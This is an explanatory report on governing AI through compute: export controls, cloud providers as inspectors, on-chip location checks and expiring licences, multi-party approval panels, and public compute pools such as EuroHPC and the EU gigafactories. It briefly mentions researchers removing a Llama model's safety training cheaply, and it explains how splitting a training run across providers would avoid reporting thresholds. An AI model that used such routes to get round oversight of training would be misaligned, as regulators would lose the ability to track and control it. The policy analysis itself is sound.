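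A network can't easily keep the power to pause in an emergency while preventing its misuse. Steeves has published a plan to decentralise Bittensor fully by about December 2027, according to Blockworks. Today, two people can order a pause immediately. Under the voting system now in development, a pause would have to pass the same two stages as any other privileged operation. The key holders would have up to seven days to approve it, and the reviewers' stage would normally take another one to two days, unless at least 75% of the reviewers voted to act sooner.

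## Governments as gatekeepers of compute

Two people can pause Bittensor, and some researchers want governments to have a similar power over the much larger pools where companies train leading models. Governments could then stop a training run that might produce a dangerous system. But they could also use that power to stop harmless projects, or to let only their friends continue.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

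*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for regulating AI through compute because of the same four properties that make compute easy for an operator to withhold. Large AI projects are detectable because they need data centres with thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse a particular buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. They are quantifiable because officials can count them and know roughly how fast each one is. Very few companies can make them, and even TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

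A government could also regulate AI chips without affecting most computing. In 2022, AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, steer computing power towards useful projects and enforce rules. They don't endorse particular policies and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which could afford to comply with strict rules more easily than a start-up could.

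Controlling compute is a poor way to govern small models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundredth of the computing that went into models like GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models with a single chip and $200. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues thought that training across a very large number of scattered machines was not yet feasible, but strangers have since trained a modest model, Covenant-72B, over the internet.

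### Cloud companies as inspectors

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies that run compute pools act as intermediaries, so that governments would not have to watch every data centre themselves. Airlines do something similar when they check passengers' identities, as do banks when they look for money laundering. The paper describes four roles for these companies.

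| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect customers' models and data | Keep thieves from copying a model |
| Record keeper | Keep summaries of who used how much computing | Help investigators trace a developer after an accident |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and claims | Confirm that a training run stayed below a legal limit |
| Enforcer | Restrict or stop service | Refuse capacity to a developer without a required licence |

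Providers already keep many records for billing and repair. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell from these records whether a customer is training a model or running one. Providers cannot tell what data the customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, unless they can also see the customer's code and data.

A provider also sees only its own part of a customer's work. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days. In a number format common in training, each has a peak speed of 990 × 10¹² operations a second, and the developer achieves 30% of that:

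```
50,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations
```

That is over the threshold. But if the developer trains for 45 days with one provider, then moves the saved model to another and trains for 45 more, each provider records about 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and neither has to report it. Regulators could detect this by combining the two companies' records, though the combined records would be a tempting target for spies.

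Google and xAI train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute, but the company would then be inspecting itself, so the government would still need its own inspectors.

Sastry and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the conditions for access to compute and cloud companies to apply them, roughly as Swift applies the EU's sanctions. They do not want cloud companies to decide which developers get access, because a company that earns money from a customer has a reason to be lenient. Under this arrangement, the government would share the providers' power to close accounts.

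Heim and colleagues say that lawmakers must weigh new reporting duties against the potential for misuse and government overreach. Sastry and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could also infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They add that corporations might capture the regulator for their own ends.

### What Washington controls so far

American governments have used compute mostly to hold back China, and much less to supervise developers at home. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

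| Measure | What it covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Chip sales to most of the world | Not enforced; the government announced its repeal in May 2025 |
| Cloud customer identification | Foreign customers of American clouds | Proposed in January 2024; no confirmed report of a final rule |
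| Remote Access Security Act | Use of controlled chips over the internet | The House passed it in January 2026; no confirmed report that it is law |
| Chip Security Act | Location of exported chips | In the annual defence bill; not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Congress's oversight of chip exports | In the annual defence bill; not yet law |

Export licensing lets officials approve a sale, refuse it or attach conditions. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license sales of a weaker Nvidia chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue, so a control meant to protect national security also became a source of income. Approval doesn't guarantee that sales continue. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it was licensed to ship to China.

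The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have made the US government the gatekeeper of AI chips for most of the world. It would have let 18 allies buy chips with few limits, barred sales to China and other adversaries, and capped sales to everyone else. The Trump administration abandoned it two days before companies were due to comply.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, welcomes that decision and argues against the newer bills. In 1998 he voted for a law that put American satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

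The satellite example is a fair warning, but Huawei's chip count probably overstates its progress. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts China's AI chip production this year at only 1–2% of America's, a figure that presumably reflects how much weaker the Chinese chips are.

The proposed rule would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that train very large models. It rested partly on the October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Heim and colleagues wanted similar checks on the largest American customers, since a domestic developer could also cause an accident.

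Export rules mainly cover the movement of goods, so a Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips may still be able to rent them in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control this kind of remote use. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the White House has also added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act.

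The Overwatch and Chip Security Acts will probably become law. On 3 December the last senator whose consent they needed agreed to include them in the defence bill, which Eastland notes has passed every year for half a century. But a year earlier, Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act from that year's bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could send them to China.

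### How a chip could show where it is

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, so that officials could tell whether anyone had diverted them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would accept software, hardware or "periodic" inspections of the buyer's site as the mechanism. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the buyer can hide the evidence first.

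The most demanding option is for the chip to answer signals, or pings, from servers in known places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the general method, which could work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
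4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
5. Servers elsewhere do the same, and the regulator combines the results.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

```
greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

reply in  4 milliseconds:    4 ÷ 2 × 200 =   400 km
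reply in 40 milliseconds:   40 ÷ 2 × 200 = 4,000 km
```

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A 40-millisecond reply doesn't prove that the chip was smuggled, because a busy network can also cause delay. A smuggler could put a relay computer in Singapore, but without the chip's secret key it would have to forward the server's number to Shanghai and wait for the chip's answer.

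The method is less useful near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so knowing that a chip is within 400 kilometres of Hanoi does not rule out that it is in China. According to the 2025 paper, network measurements are not sufficient on their own.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rough prototype already works on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own version. Manufacturers could add the feature through a software update. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has nevertheless called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

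Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the bill's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The prototype makes Foster's account believable, at least for tracking approximate locations.

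### A licence that expires

A location check tells the government where a chip is but doesn't turn it off. Sastry and colleagues describe a stronger mechanism, an on-chip licence that a regulator renews from time to time. It could work even on a chip with no internet connection:

1. The manufacturer stores the regulator's public key in a protected part of the chip. The chip can use this key to recognise the regulator's signature, but nobody can use it to forge one.
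2. The regulator signs a licence that names the chip and sets an expiry date or a maximum amount of computing.
3. The owner loads the licence, from a memory stick if necessary.
4. The chip checks the signature and keeps its own count of time or operations.
5. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new one.

The regulator can then cut off an owner by doing nothing. Short licences stop smuggled chips sooner, but they also make accidents worse. Suppose that licences expire at an even rate, and a fault stops the regulator from issuing new ones for three days:

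| Length of licence | Longest a smuggled chip could keep working | Legal chips stopped after three days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 43% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 3% |

An attacker who took control of the signing system could cause the same damage deliberately. Sastry and colleagues think such remote controls may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

The possibility of such controls has already caused trouble for Nvidia in China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that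 the chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers could exploit such switches.

China published no technical evidence for its claim, and it had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. But buyers can't easily check that a chip has no hidden switch, so even an unproven claim may help Huawei. If Congress requires location checks, foreign buyers will know that their chips report their location to an outside party, and Nvidia may find it harder to convince them that the chips have no other hidden functions.

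### Sharing the gate with allies

The Diffusion Rule sorted America's allies into groups without their agreement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build and govern AI infrastructure together in a "loose network" with no formal organisation. Phillips-Robins advised the US Commerce Secretary when the Commerce Department wrote the rule.

A June 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. In the United States, the data centre would be worth roughly $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would destroy.

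| Change | Loss for an American data centre |
|---|---|
| Opening is delayed by a year | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Opening quickly therefore matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. The United States and the United Arab Emirates lead the ranking, with average times to first operation of about 24 and 22 months, and Germany comes last. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

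Phillips-Robins and colleagues call these results tentative because much of the relevant information is confidential. The estimate for the Emirates also leaves out delays from the war with Iran, which struck two AWS data centres there in March 2026.

Domestically, the paper recommends that governments speed up approval for projects that use clean energy or pay for grid upgrades, and discourage companies from filling the queue with speculative requests for electricity. Internationally, it proposes quicker reviews of allied investment, common testing rules and joint research on safety. It also suggests a new version of the Diffusion Rule that would give coalition members better access to chips, perhaps after negotiation with allies.

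Negotiation would give allies more say than they had in 2025, but the United States would still hold most of the bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues counter that hosting data centres gives a country leverage, because losing even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would hurt. This is plausible in an emergency. In ordinary times, as they acknowledge, a host country does not automatically control the models on its soil, and foreign-run systems soon fall behind without updates.

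It is also unclear how much Washington wants to share. All 24 organisations that signed agreements with the US Department of Energy's Genesis programme in December 2025 are American, according to War on the Rocks. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that middle-sized powers pool their compute, talent and data instead. They would be less exposed to American decisions but would start far behind. By the Forum's figures, the EU has just 5% of the world's AI compute.

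### Would restricting access make anyone safer?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay that the more powerful AI becomes, the more dangerous it is to reserve it for governments and a few companies. He wrote that those with access could dominate everyone else, and that people who want that power would fight to control access.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that restrictions weaken society's resilience, because fewer people can study the models and build defences, and everyone comes to depend on a few systems. They would rather strengthen the possible targets of AI-enabled attacks.

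How convincing this is depends on the danger. Defenders can use the same AI as attackers to find and repair software flaws, but they may have no equally quick answer to an engineered disease. Sastry and colleagues accept part of the objection. They would reserve controls on compute for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards, and apply them only to computing on an industrial scale. At $3 an hour for an H100, a run at the 2023 threshold is certainly expensive:

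```
10²⁶ ÷ (990 × 10¹² × 0.3) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 94 million chip-hours
94 million × $3 ≈ $280 million
```

Few universities or small start-ups could spend that much. But if the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $35 million after six years, and many more developers would need permission. Raising the threshold would exempt them, but by then better algorithms might let a run below the new limit produce a system that once needed far more computing. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year, which would give officials regular opportunities to change who needs permission.

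They also propose public consultation, whistleblower protection and appeals to the courts. American export controls have few of these safeguards, because the law behind them exempts the Commerce Department from the usual duty to consult the public and from most judicial review. Even with a full right of appeal, a challenge might come too late, as MCI's lawsuit against AT&T did.

Published rules may help more, because a developer can tell in advance whether it needs permission and outsiders can see when officials depart from the rules. However, a government can rewrite its rules. The Diffusion Rule, for example, lasted only four months.

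### Three approvals out of five

The remaining safeguard is to share control over whether chips run. Sastry and colleagues suggest, as a speculative idea for extreme cases, that chips could require digital signatures from several parties, such as regulators, auditors or an international body, before starting a very large job. Some nuclear weapons have locks that similarly require more than one authorised person.

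Suppose a five-member panel must approve every training run above a threshold. Each member has a 10% chance of being under the influence of a company that wants to cheat. Each also has a 20% chance of failing to answer in time. If members are independent of one another, the chance that the company controls at least three of them is:

```
10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%
```

The same method gives the other figures in the table. The last column counts only delays from members who don't answer.

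| Signatures needed | Company can force through a dangerous run | Company can block a rival's run | A harmless run stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 67% |

Requiring three of five signatures works well because a company needs the support of three members either to approve its own run or to block someone else's. Requiring all five would make an improper approval almost impossible, but any one member could block a rival's run, and most harmless runs would stall. Sastry and colleagues likewise warn that vetoes could give each party that holds one enormous power.

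The risk of abuse is low only if the members are independent. If one president can appoint and dismiss three of the five members, a company with a 10% chance of influencing the president has a 10% chance of controlling the panel, regardless of the other two members.

A deadlocked panel delays a run that needs its approval to start, but can't stop one already under way. If licences expire, however, deadlock over renewal shuts the machines down. One compromise would let any two members order a single pause of a few days but require three to extend it. Two members could then act in an emergency without being able to keep a rival offline for months.

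Members would also need enough information to judge a run, and some of it could be valuable to competitors. Sastry and colleagues hope that cryptographic proofs might eventually confirm specific facts about a run without revealing the rest.

The panel would need to approve updates to the software that checks the signatures, as well as training runs. A chip maker such as Nvidia would write that software. If the company could install a new version on its own, it could bypass the panel by changing the rule from three of five signatures to one of one, and a government with authority over the company could order it to do so.

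## Publicly owned compute pools

A publicly owned pool could offer accelerators to a developer that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all turned away. A licensing authority can stop a training run, but it has no accelerators to offer. The European Union, the United States, India and California each have a programme that supporters call public compute, though in several of them private companies own most of the machines or nobody has bought any yet.

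### What is running and what governments have promised

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, buys supercomputers for the EU and more than 30 countries. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators. EuroHPC is also choosing companies to build up to seven larger data centres called AI gigafactories.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on machines that companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia provide. The IndiaAI Mission, which India's government approved in March 2024, subsidises the rental of privately owned accelerators. CalCompute has not been built, but California's AI safety law of September 2025 provides for a group of academics, labour representatives and technical experts to design it and report by January 2027.

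| Programme | Accelerators running | Accelerators promised | Public budget | Operator | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers | About 54,000 in the four largest machines | More, in AI machines now being bought | About €7 billion, 2021–2027 | Public supercomputing centres | Researchers, companies and public bodies in the EU and associated countries |
| EU gigafactories | None | Up to 600,000 | Up to €10 billion, about €2 billion of it firm | Consortia, mostly private | Customers worldwide |
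| NAIRR | Equivalent of about 5,000 H100s at launch | No fixed number | Planners proposed $2.6 billion over six years; no confirmed report of full funding | National Science Foundation, with other agencies and companies | US researchers and teachers, and some small firms with federal grants |
| IndiaAI | More than 38,000 on offer by early 2026 | 10,000 originally | About $1.2 billion over five years, a little under half for compute | Private cloud companies | Indian start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies |
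| CalCompute | None | None | No confirmed funding | Preferably the University of California | Undecided |

India's figure counts chips that suppliers have agreed to provide, so fewer may be in use.

Reports differ on how many chips each gigafactory will have. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives at least 100,000 per site. The Greek news report *Η Ελλάδα στις χώρες που διεκδικούν τα AI gigafactories της ΕΕ* (Sofokleous10, 2026) gives 25,000–75,000 for each of four smaller sites and 40,000–100,000 for each of three larger ones. The lower figures fit the tender better. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, a smaller site must start with at least as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory and then triple that number, while a larger site must eventually reach at least four times as many. If the most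 powerful AI factory has about 25,000, those multiples give about 75,000 and 100,000, which match the tops of the Greek report's ranges.

ITPro's funding limits also show how much of the plan depends on money that doesn't exist yet:

```
EU money, first phase:    4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion
EU money, second phase:   4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion
```

Member states must at least match both amounts. But the €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, which governments haven't agreed on, as the advocacy group Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

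### How EuroHPC divides machine time

The EU pays up to half the cost of EuroHPC's largest machines and up to 35% for mid-range ones. The regulation published on EUR-Lex gives it a proportional share of machine time, and the host country or group of countries allocates the rest. EuroHPC therefore controls at most half of JUPITER's machine time, equivalent to 12,000 accelerators.

Research groups apply for some of the EU's share through one of several open calls. Access is free, and any European organisation can apply for research whose results it will publish, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The limits below come from ADR Association (2025), a European AI industry group, and *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) by IT4I, a Czech supercomputing centre.

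| Call | Amount | Length of access | Time from cut-off date to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Small fixed amount | 2 or 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Development | Small fixed amount | 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Regular | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | 12 months | 4 months |
| Extreme scale | 100,000–3 million node-hours | 12 months | 6 months |

For the two smaller calls, EuroHPC checks only whether a project is technically feasible. For the larger ones, outside scientists also judge the project's excellence, its likely impact and the quality of its plan. A standing panel of scientists, the Access Resource Committee, takes part in the evaluation. EuroHPC's governing board, whose members are the EU and the participating countries, then approves the list of winners.

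A node-hour is one machine running for one hour, and each of JUPITER's roughly 6,000 nodes has four accelerators. If the upper limit for extreme-scale projects applied there, a project granted the maximum could use all of JUPITER for about three weeks, or 1,400 of its accelerators for a year. Six months is also a long time for a start-up to wait, but start-ups can use separate AI Factory calls, including one called Fast Lane.

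Paying commercial users can have at most 20% of the EU's share of computing time, which is a tenth of the total on JUPITER. Axner (2021), in *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures*, says prices should cover the machine's full cost and stay close to market rates. The ADR Association lists up to 25% of EuroHPC's share for AI in science.

The governing board can also give computing time without the usual peer review to projects it considers strategic. It did so for Destination Earth, a detailed computer model of the planet, in *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024). In October 2026 it endorsed the project again for 2027–2028.

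If the EU requests machine time for a health or climate emergency, a crisis, or a case it considers essential to its security and defence, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access without review. The regulation leaves the details to the governing board and has no rule about which users' jobs should be displaced.

The regulation's articles on allocation also contain no appeal procedure. A rejected applicant could try suing in the EU's General Court or complaining to the European Ombudsman, but either would probably take longer than the 12 months an allocation lasts. Applying again in the next round would usually be quicker.

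EuroHPC is building an orchestration layer to connect its machines. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) describes a platform with a single identity for each user, shared resource allocation and a "smart scheduler". EuroHPC planned a first release for early 2026 and a second for the end of that year. Users would no longer need a separate account at each centre. But whoever controls the shared identity system could lock a user out of every connected machine at once, which no single centre can do today.

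### Free computing and paid computing

A senior Commission official told reporters that Europe's existing computing infrastructure was "saturated with demand", according to Sofokleous10. Companies considering gigafactory bids are much less confident about demand. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's unnamed sources, reports that very few firms want to rent computing to train their own models.

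Both accounts could be right. EuroHPC mostly gives its computing away, so a long queue for it doesn't show that anyone would pay to use a gigafactory. Fakti.bg also reports that the tender requires an even split between training and inference, while industry experts put current demand at roughly 30% training and 70% inference.

The bidding gives the doubters some support. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals, when the Commission had expected four or five. The formal call opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November, which EuroHPC extended in October. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived by then, though the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for large contracts often wait until the end. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, blamed the delay on member states that needed time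 to arrange financing, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

EuroHPC then extended the deadline for the three larger sites again, to 30 December. Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* relays a Handelsblatt report that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a planned German bid. Withdrawals weeks before the deadline are better evidence of weak confidence than the absence of bids in October.

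### What a public pool can train

If one developer had all of JUPITER for 90 days, at the speed and efficiency used earlier for H100s, it could perform:

```
24,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations
```

That is more than enough to train a model like GPT-4, from 2023, which would take about five weeks. A model like Grok 4 would need the whole machine for more than two years. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), adopted by EU governments, similarly describes Europe's most advanced AI factories as able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models".

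Colossus 1, the site that Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has about nine times as many accelerators as JUPITER. Google's computing power, spread over many sites, equals that of around 200 JUPITERs. The US government owns some machines larger than JUPITER, such as El Capitan, which has about 44,500 accelerators, but it built El Capitan for nuclear-weapons work.

A full-size gigafactory would narrow the gap. With 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B200 and half of them available for training, it could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, roughly half the compute used to train Grok 4. Given the timetable, no site is likely to be that large before 2029. By then a gigafactory may have faster chips than the B200, but its competitors will have faster chips too.

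JUPITER is already large enough that university researchers can use it to build specialised scientific models, adapt published ones or test them for safety, without renting compute from a company whose products they may be criticising.

### What stays outside public control

The gigafactories are public pools mostly in name. A consortium pays for and runs each site, and public bodies promise to buy computing time once it opens. Open Future reports that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Matching national money brings the public share to up to 34%, but doesn't cover buildings, electricity or staff. If a gigafactory cost €5 billion, including €3 billion for computing equipment, public buyers would pay up to about €1 billion, a fifth of the total.

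The company that represents the consortium must be under European control, but its largest customers need not be. Under the tender, hyperscalers can sign up as "anchor customers" and run their share of the capacity themselves, and their services may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Microsoft might therefore rent much of the gigafactory, and a European developer that Microsoft had refused to serve would depend mainly on the publicly purchased compute time for access.

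IndiaAI relies even more on private hardware. Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley*, an opinion article by the head of an AI infrastructure company, says one Indian company, Yotta, owns the machines that run over half of the programme's computing. It says Yotta has more than 16,000 H100s. That would be only 42% of the 38,000 chips on the government's list, so either Yotta has expanded or many of the listed chips aren't in use. In February 2026 India's public translation service, Bhashini, moved from foreign hyperscalers to Yotta's cloud. Bhashini is now better protected against an American order to cut off service, but Yotta can still close its account.

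EuroHPC's supercomputers are the most public of these pools, because public bodies own and run them. But they use accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, and several, including JUPITER, also use Nvidia's network equipment. Their centres commonly use the Slurm scheduler, which Nvidia now develops. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. These letters would be of little use if the US government refused an export licence.

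### Sharing a pool between countries

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want governments to share one large AI laboratory, as they share CERN, the particle-physics centre near Geneva. CERN's member states have one vote each and pay roughly in proportion to national income. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in January 2025 that an AI equivalent would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, more than three times the public money planned for the gigafactories.

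In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited countries including India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool their computing power and investment, GZERO Media reports. He called this a "third way" that would reduce dependence on the United States and China. There is no confirmed account of how members would divide votes or machine time.

Suppose five countries contribute 45%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the money. The voting rule would change who controls the pool:

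| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision |
|---|---|
| One vote each | Any three countries, including the three smallest, which pay 30% |
| Votes in proportion to money | The largest with any other except the smallest, or all four others together |
| More than half of both countries and money | The largest with any two others, or all four others together |

Countries participating in EuroHPC have equal votes on general administration, but only those that contribute to a machine can vote on buying and operating it.

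Members could divide machine time in proportion to their contributions, but they would still have to decide what form a share takes. In a pool of 100,000 accelerators, the smallest country's 5% could be 5,000 accelerators all year or the entire pool for 18 days, which is the same amount of computing. A training run that took 18 days on the entire pool would take a year on 5,000 accelerators, if the model fitted on them at all.

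*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* suggests giving control to the people who use the pool. It draws on the work of the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for centuries without a private owner or state control. She found that the durable ones tended to let users help change the rules, match what members took to what they contributed, settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and increase penalties for repeat violations. On a compute pool, a first offence might bring a warning, a second a lower place in the queue and a third a suspension.

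*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* lists EuroHPC and NAIRR among existing examples of pooled public computing. EuroHPC meets some of Ostrom's conditions, such as clear rules about who may use the machines. It falls short on letting users change the rules, because governments hold the votes and users have seats only on an advisory board. If users held the votes, however, they could favour their own fields over newcomers, and a small community could not pay for 100,000 accelerators.

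### Cost, delay and politics

Sovereignty in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years, according to a Center for European Policy Analysis estimate cited by GZERO Media. A modest public pool costs much less but also does less to replace the hyperscalers.

Public buyers are also slow. The gigafactory call opened more than half a year late, and e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that planned public support had fallen from €20 billion to €10 billion. On 17 November 2026, EuroHPC's board approved cancelling one tender for an industrial supercomputer and launching another, according to the list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. Delay is particularly harmful when chips age within a few years. Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC can upgrade a machine only once, for at most 30% of its original price, so a public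 machine that opens late may remain outdated until it is replaced.

Politics also affects where the chips go. Every gigafactory bid needs the support of at least one member state, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain have backed bids for the three largest sites. One group plans to spread a single gigafactory over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. The group argues that this would give it more sources of clean electricity and make it less dependent on any one site. But slower links between the sites may limit the size of the models it can train.

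A single giant site would avoid that problem but create the danger of centralisation that Davidson and colleagues describe. If it became the world's largest pool, whoever controlled its governing board or emergency powers could use it for a purpose no reviewer had approved. JUPITER is too small to pose that danger, but a pool that rivalled Google's could. Several public pools under separate boards would be safer, since a developer refused by one board could apply to another.
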